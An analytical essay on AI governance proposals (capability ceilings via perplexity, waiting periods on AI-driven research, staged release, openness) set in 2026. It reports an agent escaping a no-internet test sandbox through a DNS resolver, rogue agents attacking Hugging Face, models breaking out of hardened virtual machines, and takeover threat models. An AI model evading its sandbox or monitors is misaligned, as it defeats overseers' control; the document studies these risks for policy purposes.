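The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be a single agent. He imagined a large collection of separate services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design for faults. The first service's job ends when it delivers the drawings, and it has no further goal of getting the bridge built. Drexler thought services could also automate AI research, with some proposing new designs and others training or testing them. Together, these services would improve AI technology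 without any single AI improving itself.

In this arrangement no system has long-term goals or a view of the whole, but customers could still buy almost any task they could specify. The weakness is that somebody has to pass the work from one service to the next. A job with 200 one-minute steps takes about 37 hours if a person spends ten minutes reviewing each result, and a little over three hours without the person. A customer therefore has good reason to write a program that connects the services automatically, and the combination may pursue a goal even though none of its parts does. Developers have already moved far in this direction. The OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were agents, which choose their own next steps.

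The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues (2025) proposed another design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act, and that a developer could keep the intelligence and remove most of the rest. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would try to explain why people wrote what they did, whereas language models learn by imitating the text. If an engineer wrote in an email that a bridge was safe, Scientist AI would consider whether the engineer was mistaken or lying.

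The system would also keep several theories in play instead of choosing the best one. It would estimate the probability of an answer by averaging over theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory has a 95 percent probability and predicts that an action is harmless, while another has a 5 percent probability and predicts a catastrophe. A system that considers both theories would estimate the risk at 5 percent, instead of the zero it would get from the likelier theory alone. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail for other AIs, blocking any action whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold. They also expect Scientist AI to help human researchers, including those trying to build a safe superintelligence.

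A threshold for single actions does not limit the total risk, though. An agent that took 100,000 actions, each with a probability of harm just under a threshold of one in 10,000, would cause about ten harmful events on average. Someone also has to define harm, which is difficult when the danger is a gradual accumulation of power. And Bengio's design offers less protection against the people who own the AI than against an AI with aims of its own, because a user could turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer.

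### A capability ceiling

A capability ceiling applies to a system whatever its role. If it works, it also prevents the owners from using the system to dominate the world, because the system is too weak to do that for anyone. The developer gives up whatever stronger systems might have achieved, but a ceiling set at the level of late 2026 still allows expert programming and original mathematics.

The most prominent current proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026. Its first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as AI safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Its second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass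 each successive threshold.

In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman cite the danger of misaligned AI but also argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and they want every leading developer to make the same commitment.

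Developers would train models up to an agreed limit, stop, and continue only once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough for the next stage. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This builds on *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist had published eight days earlier. One of his examples of a sufficient advance in safeguards is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AIs read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well on stronger models, partly because those models will be more aware of when someone is testing them. If he is right, a developer that keeps training stronger models cannot rely on its tests to detect problems in time.

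A limit "relative to people" could rise a long way. Altman and Brockman would let it rise as human abilities grow, and much of that growth may come from using AI. If the standard is a scientist with an AI assistant, each stronger assistant raises the limit for the next model. A limit based on what people can do without AI would be much stricter, and the best models have already passed it in some fields.

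Constantin notes that OpenAI does not specify the first limit, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not. Faisal adds that the proposal gives no timetable and mentions no role for government. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

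That is a fair description of its present effect, since any developer can say it is still below a limit that has no number. If someone supplied the number, the second principle would constrain developers, because they would then have to justify going further. OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence that the company is willing to stop temporarily at what it calls "a real competitive cost". It is weaker evidence that the company would stay below a limit for years if the safeguards proved hard to build.

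### Perplexity as a measure of capability

A ceiling needs a measure that different developers can share. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the passage has *N* tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*_N, then

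perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A model that gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because the product of the probabilities is 1/512 and the cube root of 512 is 8. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score 1.

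Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. Pretraining loss is this value at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Pachocki's essay made OpenAI's pretraining loss figures public for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These figures must be logarithms, since perplexity cannot be less than 1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.7.

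| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| OpenAI's newest models | under 0.8 | under 2.3 | about 45% or more |
| Pachocki's window | 0.68 to 0.7 | about 2.0 | about 50% |

Small differences in log-perplexity compound with every token. On a 1,000-token program, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.8 gives the correct text a probability about 10⁸² times as high as GPT-3.5 does.

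Two models' scores are comparable only if both have predicted the same text, because some text, such as a tax form, is easier to predict than a poem and so has a lower perplexity. The text must also be new to both models, since a model that had memorised it would score well without being any more intelligent. OpenAI measured its published figures on its internal codebase, as Faisal points out, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. If OpenAI shared the code, its rivals could train on it. Setting one limit for all developers would probably require a third party to keep a secret set of texts and run every developer's models on it.

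Even on the same text, the score depends on how a model divides words into tokens. Suppose two models give a sentence the same total probability, 1/4,096. If one divides it into four tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although the second has predicted the sentence no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token solves this problem, as long as everyone agrees to do it.

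### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity reflects only what a model learns in pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those scores are from Epoch's index, as their scale suggests, the difference equals about sixteen months of progress at the frontier's usual rate of 16.6 points a year.

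The history of OpenAI's models supports this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A ceiling on pretraining scores set just above GPT-4's in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.2, so a ceiling would have much more effect now.

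How much more is uncertain, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a useful estimate. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a linear equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models, whose perplexity was also improving, gained 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore about 52 percent as fast (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent).

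If the same holds for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and there is reason to expect a smaller effect, because the models in his sample came from developers who were free to improve their pretraining. Under a limit, those developers would move money and researchers to whatever it did not cover. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might then advance suddenly when the limit rose, with the best-prepared developer gaining the most.

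Perplexity also stays the same when a developer gives a model a web browser, lets it think for longer, or runs a million copies instead of ten. Many copies working together might be dangerous even if each one were below the ceiling. A limit meant to prevent domination would have to cover the whole system, including its tools and computing power.

A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, which would make its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice such a crude trick, but it would be harder to notice that a developer had made its model slightly worse at predicting kinds of text that don't matter to customers.

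Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing developers and the gains that come after pretraining. He also admits that nobody knows how far below today's scores the minimum perplexity lies, though it must be above 1 because some of what people write is impossible to predict.

Perplexity also does not measure any particular danger. A ceiling should sit below the level at which an AI could, for example, disable a country's defences, but a developer cannot tell from a perplexity score where that level is. Pachocki writes of the capabilities he expects next, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A developer that set the limit at 0.7 would be guessing, and might not learn that the guess was wrong until it had trained the model.

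Despite all this, perplexity has advantages over the alternatives. A limit on training compute would miss improvements in efficiency, which let developers build a stronger model with the same hardware. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Larsen and colleagues find it harder to manipulate than a rule that developers must write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. They judge that a freeze on perplexity for the next few months would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, took a similar position for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that a complete set of rules would have to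 make up for its drawbacks as a limit. The most plausible use of perplexity is therefore as one of several limits, with direct tests of dangerous abilities on the finished system. (Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which Landymore (2026) describes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, restricts the speed of development and sets no ceiling.)

### Too weak to stop a stronger rival

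Whatever the method, limiting a system enough to make it safe may leave it too weak to stop a stronger one that somebody else builds.

OpenAI's leaders accept much of this. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Pachocki as saying in September that OpenAI would hold back from further scaling by itself if necessary, but could not solve the problem alone. Altman and Brockman also want common rules so that caution does not put a developer at a disadvantage. If rivals accepted the same ceiling, the dilemma would disappear, at least while they kept to it, but a project cannot bring that about by itself.

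One reply is that weaker systems can defend themselves if there are enough of them. By the earlier measure, strength is hardware multiplied by software capability. If developers who respect the ceiling run 80 percent of the world's AI hardware and a defector runs 5 percent, the defector needs software 16 times as capable to match them, which takes four doublings. The others have two years to notice and respond if the defector's software capability doubles every six months, but only four months if it doubles every month. They can use that time to repair software and protect laboratories and power grids, and much of this work does not require an AI as strong as the attacker's.

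This reply is reasonable against a small defector in a slow takeoff. It is much weaker if the defector is a major power with a third of the world's hardware, or needs only one undefended route. Some abilities may also have no weaker counterpart, so extra copies of the weaker system may not help if the stronger one invents a kind of attack that nobody below the ceiling can understand.

A project could also treat the limit as temporary and use its restricted system to help make a stronger one safe. OpenAI's evolving limits fit this idea, as does Bengio's hope that Scientist AI could help design a trustworthy superintelligence. The work would have to move faster than rivals, and people would have to be able to check it. A restricted system that could solve alignment might be close to the level of capability that the restriction was meant to rule out. But alignment research does not obviously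 require skill at hacking or persuasion, so a system without those skills might still be good at it.

Alternatively, the project could stay below the ceiling only while its rivals did. It might keep chips and training methods ready so that it could catch up if a rival exceeded the ceiling. Rivals would then gain less from exceeding it, but training a new model takes months, so the project would need to detect the violation early. It would also have to remain able to build a dangerous system quickly, and a false alarm could start the race that the ceiling was supposed to prevent.

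None of these replies gives a careful project the AI it might most want, one that is safe and can also stop every rival by itself. An AI that could reliably prevent everyone else from building a stronger one would already be very close to having a decisive strategic advantage, and so would the people who control it. A project that is serious about preventing such an advantage has to give up that ability too, and accept that its safety will depend partly on what others do.

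## Slowing the use of AI to build stronger AI

A capability ceiling limits how far a project goes. A project can also limit how fast it goes, above all by slowing the loop in which each AI model helps to build the next. If that loop speeds up enough, a lead of a few weeks could become decisive. The loop has four steps:

1. The project trains a model.
2. Researchers use the model inside the company to write code, filter training data, speed up calculations on chips and run experiments.
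3. They pick out the improvements that work and build them into the next training run.
4. That run produces a stronger model, which does research faster than its predecessor did.

People still take part in every round of using AI to build stronger AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean a loop that runs without people taking part in or understanding it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he thinks AI cannot do this yet but could soon.

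A project can interrupt the loop by delaying a training run, keeping a newly trained model away from capability research for a while, or requiring people to approve each improvement before it enters training. Anthropic has begun to check how major new algorithms affect a model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher and find ways to keep people involved, according to its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Human approval is a safeguard only while the reviewers understand what they approve. A reviewer can study one proposed change a day, but would mostly have to trust the AI's summaries if there were a thousand.

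### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a trial waiting period of 14 days, which begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). During that time, the company will not use the new model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. It may use the model for cybersecurity, alignment and other work directly on safety as soon as it has judged the model safe. Researchers can continue to use older models for any purpose.

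Amodei also wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier company. InfoQ reports that the wait would start at 60 to 90 days and apply to frontier models with markedly greater capabilities. A regulator could extend it. Amodei calls Anthropic's shorter wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company has also postponed the full internal deployment of another frontier model while it improves testing and monitoring.

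### How much time a wait adds

Suppose that the first research cycle takes 90 days and that each new model does research twice as fast as the last, so every later cycle takes half as long. Ten cycles then take

90 + 45 + 22.5 + … ≈ 180 days.

The last five cycles together take less than six days, and even a thousand cycles would take no more than 180 days. A fixed wait slows the later cycles far more than the early ones. Waiting 14 days lengthens the first cycle by about 16 percent, but it makes the tenth, which would otherwise take about four hours, 80 times as long.

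| Wait per cycle | Ten cycles, if research stops during each wait | Ten cycles, if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 180 days |
| 14 days | 320 days | about 230 days |
| 60 days | 780 days | about 340 days |
| 90 days | 1,080 days | about 405 days |

The middle column overstates the delay, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. The last column assumes that researchers always use the newest model whose waiting period has ended, that each model does research half as fast as its successor, and that every cycle needs the same amount of work. The count starts when a model has just finished training. On these assumptions, a 14-day wait adds about 50 days to the ten cycles instead of 140.

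The difference affects whether a lead becomes decisive. Suppose each cycle doubles capability and both the leader and its rival observe the waits. If research stopped during every wait, capability could not double in less than 14 days, so a 90-day lead would make the leader at most 2^(90/14), or about 86, times as capable as its rival. With 60-day waits the maximum would be about 2.8 times, and with 90-day waits it would be 2.

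That protection disappears if older models keep working. In the 90-day case, each of the last four cycles takes only 11 days, because a model that has finished its wait can build several new generations while those generations are still waiting. A regulator could restore the limit by barring a company from training a new frontier model until its previous one has finished its wait.

The example probably exaggerates how fast the loop would become. No company can complete a cycle in four hours if a training run takes weeks. If every cycle took at least 30 days, the ten cycles would take 375 days without waits, and ten 14-day waits would add at most 37 percent.

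A waiting period also doesn't limit how much one model can improve on the last. According to InfoQ, Pachocki warns that AI could cause a sudden jump well before it can run the whole loop by itself. OpenAI's models began to solve one open mathematical problem after another once their log-perplexity fell to about 0.76, and Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries could come in pretraining research as early as 2027. A company that made such a discovery on the fifteenth day could put several ordinary generations of progress into its next model without breaking the rule.

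### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI stopped because of a security failure. On September 20, one of its agents was taking an information-search test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI disclosed the incident on September 25 and said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. An employee added that the company had also stopped running its most capable models, which meant that they could do no research. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

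On October 23 the company announced that it had resumed training, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted about four weeks, counting from the disclosure.

The closest thing to a figure for the "real competitive cost" that OpenAI acknowledged comes from an earlier pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

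OpenAI was still roughly level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in November, which is some evidence that the September pause did not set it back much. However, Anthropic had also paused some of its own training by early September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

OpenAI's experience also shows that the usefulness of a pause depends on the work done during it. The company announced its first set of improvements on August 18, and an agent got around them about a month later. Before the second restart, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new training environment. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

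### What the extra time is for

Amodei used to think that slowing down made little sense because he could not see how developers would use the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares trying to solve alignment with them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave, so researchers can study how this happens and test remedies. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

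He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that estimate is right, even a delay of a few months would be valuable, provided defences improved in the meantime.

Anthropic has begun to use its delay for this kind of work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capability researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. It is also cleaning up its training data and building restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though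 that number means little unless we know how serious they were. The staff moves may matter more, because they shift effort from capability to safety even after training restarts.

None of this yet adds up to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and a company would need 26 waits of 14 days to gain a full year, even if all other research stopped during them. Two weeks is also short for a careful investigation of a new model. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait. Amodei defends the shorter wait on the grounds that it breaks the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. It does, but the previous model can start that work instead.

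Delay can do harm even if no rival exploits it. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, every month of delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he has to weigh those deaths against the chance of a disaster that could kill far more people.

Some researchers doubt that there is a dangerous loop to slow down. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complaining that the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not really see the cause for concern, and that progress might or might not speed up. The measured doubling of pace at Anthropic suggests that something has changed, but it is a much smaller acceleration than in the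 example above, where the length of each cycle keeps halving.

A waiting period is easier to defend against this doubt than a long pause is. InfoQ cites an online commenter who compared it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which might have little effect in ordinary conditions but be very important in an emergency. A 14-day wait would likewise have little effect on a year-long cycle, lengthening it by less than 4 percent. It would slow a project substantially only if cycles became very short, which is when the project would most want to slow down.

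### What counts as improving a model

The waiting period depends on a distinction between safety research and capability research, but much of the work in an AI laboratory is both. Training models on human feedback began largely as alignment research, and it also made chatbots far more useful. A new model that spends its first two weeks looking for security flaws may rewrite the software that runs experiments, which may make the experiments faster. Researchers who ask it to find out why a training run produced a deceptive model may also learn how to make the next run more efficient.

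Companies could also exploit the start of the waiting period. A model is usable before its training ends, so researchers could use an unfinished version to work on its successor. They could split one large advance into several small ones and argue that none advanced the frontier. A company that is testing itself has little reason to do either, since it could abandon the rule. The temptation would be much greater under a legal requirement, particularly with a 90-day wait.

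A regulator could make the rule clearer by restricting access to the new model instead of the purpose of its use. For example, the regulator could allow only named safety teams to use the model and keep it off the systems where staff develop training methods. Inspectors could check access records more easily than they could judge a researcher's aims. But safety teams would still have to share some findings with the people who train models, or the findings would do no good.

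### The cost of waiting alone

A project that waits while its rivals carry on loses some of its lead each time. If it starts 90 days ahead and each 14-day wait shortens the lead by the full 14 days, it is 6 days ahead after six waits and behind after the seventh. A six-week training delay would use up almost half of the original lead and leave enough for three waits. If older models continue to do research half as fast as the new one during each wait, the lead shrinks by about a week each time and lasts for twelve waits. A project that expected only five more cycles before superintelligence could keep its lead whether each wait shortened it by one week or two, but nobody knows how many cycles remain.

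Amodei acknowledges the problem, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Constantin notes that only a day before his announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for part of its recent progress. Investors seem to have been less worried. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent early on November 30, a rise that *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) links to the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can accept a modest delay without losing its investors' support.

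His main reply is that the law should make everyone wait. Many people who build these systems also want a common approach. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Asking for the tools to be developed implies that they are not ready.

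Critics suspect that a common rule would protect the companies already in front. InfoQ reports one complaint that Anthropic has run most of the race and now wants the government to close the track. If every company had to wait equally long, the leader would stay the same number of days ahead, but those days would amount to a smaller lead in capability because capability would double more slowly. If the rule applied only to models that advance the whole industry's frontier, a company behind the frontier could catch up without waiting at all. The complaint would be stronger if the law also imposed heavy paperwork that small companies could not afford.

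Until there is such a law, Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes more harshly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too. Since Amodei concedes that a company can still influence its rivals from second place, the need to influence them does not justify much haste.

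Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz summarises him as saying that the United States has other ways to slow China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In October, the best Chinese open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Two 90-day waits would use up nearly all of that lead if American companies made no progress during them and Chinese developers did not wait.

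## Releasing a system in stages and sharing access to it

Once a model exists, the project has to decide who may use it and when. In a staged release, the project gives access to a few people first and to more people only after checks. The order affects the balance of power as well as safety, because anyone without access falls behind those who have it.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. In between, it looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of any. The restriction lasted only until August, when two young computer scientists from Brown University published a replica of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

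### How the stages work

A cautious project might release a current model in the following steps.

| Step | Who uses the model | Check before this step | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed testing | A small team, on isolated computers | Security of the computers and the model's files | The model gets out of the test environment |
| Internal deployment | Employees, and AI agents working for them | Tests of alignment and dangerous abilities | Monitors catch the model evading controls |
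| Selected outside users | Trusted testers and security firms | Review of internal logs, tests by outsiders | Users find a dangerous ability that the tests missed |
| General access | Any customer | Evidence that safeguards prevent serious misuse | Customers get around the safeguards |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Evidence that the model is safe without safeguards | None, because nobody can recall the copies |

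The developer can reverse any of the first four steps because it runs the model on computers it controls and can cancel an account or switch the model off. It should decide beforehand what would lead it to do either, because once customers depend on a model, people inside the company will oppose withdrawing it, whatever the reason.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the law to create some of these conditions. Outside examiners would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other risks sooner. The government could then block or reverse a release, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.

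Releasing a model to more people reveals failures that are too rare for a small group to notice. Suppose a model gives useful instructions for a weapon once in 100,000 conversations. If 1,000 testers each have 20 conversations with it, there is only an 18 percent chance that any of them sees this. With ten million conversations a day after general release, it would happen about a hundred times a day. Early stages are good for catching common problems while few people can be hurt, and for discovering uses the developer had not thought of.

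This reasoning assumes the model behaves the same way at every stage. If a misaligned model behaved well only until it had the access it needed, its good record with a thousand testers would be weak evidence of what it would do with more freedom, and adding testers would not help much.

### What can happen before release

An AI able to take over could do so before its release to customers. Inside the company, it may write the software that runs experiments, use the largest computing clusters and help train its successor. A customer's copy usually has none of that access. Internal deployment therefore probably carries the greatest risk of domination, and it comes when the fewest outsiders are watching. The attack on Hugging Face in July and the escape from OpenAI's sandbox in September both happened during the company's own tests.

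Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) studied this stage in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They describe two ways it could go badly wrong. A misaligned model that is automating research might gradually gain control of computing power and pass its aims on to later models. Or the AI might remain obedient while the company used it to pull far ahead without the public or the government noticing, which could let a handful of people gain enormous power. The report recommends that companies set rules for who and what may use an internal model, monitor that use, and tell governments about their most capable internal systems.

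Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that American and European rules often leave it unclear whether they cover a system that a company uses only internally. Rules that require an assessment on a particular date also work poorly for internal systems, because developers keep retraining them and connecting them to new tools. A model could have far more access three months after passing its assessment.

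Long internal deployment also leaves the rest of the world less able to defend itself. A company that uses every new model for four months before releasing it is four months ahead of even its best customers. Its model is then about 1.3 times as capable as theirs if capability doubles once a year, but 4 times as capable if it doubles every two months. The gap therefore grows if the company keeps the same release schedule while its research speeds up, even if it becomes no more secretive.

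This creates a problem for staged release, because careful checking takes time. If employees use a model freely while outsiders wait for the results, each extra month of checking adds a month to the company's advantage. The company could avoid this by making its own researchers wait too. Anthropic's waiting period applies to its own capability research, but lasts only two weeks.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets, already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. The administration has also reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. If this is accurate, a company can't count on keeping a dangerous model entirely to itself. But since the reviews are secret, hospitals, banks and other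 governments can't use the findings to prepare.

### Spreading the capability quickly

A project could instead share what it has as fast as possible, so that nobody gets far ahead. In the extreme case, it would publish the model's weights and training methods. Anyone with enough hardware could then match the leader.

Bostrom analysed this course in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, since more people could use the technology and build on it. It would also make a single group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. His main worry was that openness would shrink the leader's advantage in the final stage of the race. A project with a one-year lead can spend eleven months making its system safe and still finish first. If openness has reduced its lead to one month, it can hardly delay without being overtaken,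 and it will also be reluctant to use any safety method that makes the system less capable.

Sharing therefore reduces both the leader's power and the time it has to be cautious. Suppose that capability doubles every three months and that a project cuts its lead from six months to one by publishing its methods. Its advantage falls from a factor of 4 to about 1.3, and the time it could spend on safety without losing first place falls by five months. Which effect matters more depends on whether the leader would have used those months for safety work or for gaining power. Someone who trusts the leading project will thus favor openness less than someone who fears it.

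Bostrom, however, distinguished between kinds of openness. A project can publish its safety techniques and its goals while keeping its source code secret. He thought this was more plausibly beneficial, because it can make other people's systems safer, or reassure them about the leader's intentions, while helping them catch up less than sharing the code would. The distinction is less clear in practice, because much alignment research also makes models more useful.

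Even if openness gave everyone the same software, the owner of the most hardware would be the strongest. A country with 60 percent of the world's AI chips would be stronger than all the others combined. Openness also helps prevent domination only if the leader takes part. In Kokotajlo's model of secret and public discoveries, a follower that publishes its work while the leader keeps its own secret gives the leader more to build on.

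Sharing access also spreads dangerous abilities. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that the open release of highly capable models would greatly increase the risk from terrorists and other malicious users, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. The usual answer is to invest heavily in defensive technology, a strategy called defensive acceleration. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If a million people could each start a pandemic, it would be enough for one of them to choose to. Having several equally capable projects might be safer than open release, since a few large companies or states are easier to deter than a million individuals.

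### Giving defenders early access

A project can give a dangerous capability first to the people who must defend against it, rather than keeping it secret or releasing it openly. This works best when the capability is finding software flaws. An AI that finds a hole in a web browser can help an attacker break in or help the browser's maker close the hole, so whoever gets the AI first has the advantage.

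Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human security researchers. Anthropic did not put the model on sale. Through the initiative described in its *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to organisations responsible for widely used software and infrastructure, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and committed up to 100 million dollars in credits to pay for their use.

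Although Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page model card describing its abilities and risks, which it had never done before for a model it was not selling. The public had learned of Mythos about two weeks earlier than Anthropic intended. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft blog post leaked through human error and a badly configured website. The leak did not include the model itself, but restricting access protects nobody if the company cannot prevent the weights from being stolen.

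Platformer asked whether the coalition could repair the internet's security flaws before other developers caught up. The best open-weight models were only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If defenders repaired 10 percent of the remaining flaws every month, 53 percent of the original flaws would be left after six months and 28 percent after a year. Defenders also have to get users to install the repairs, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw is in every machine that hasn't installed it.

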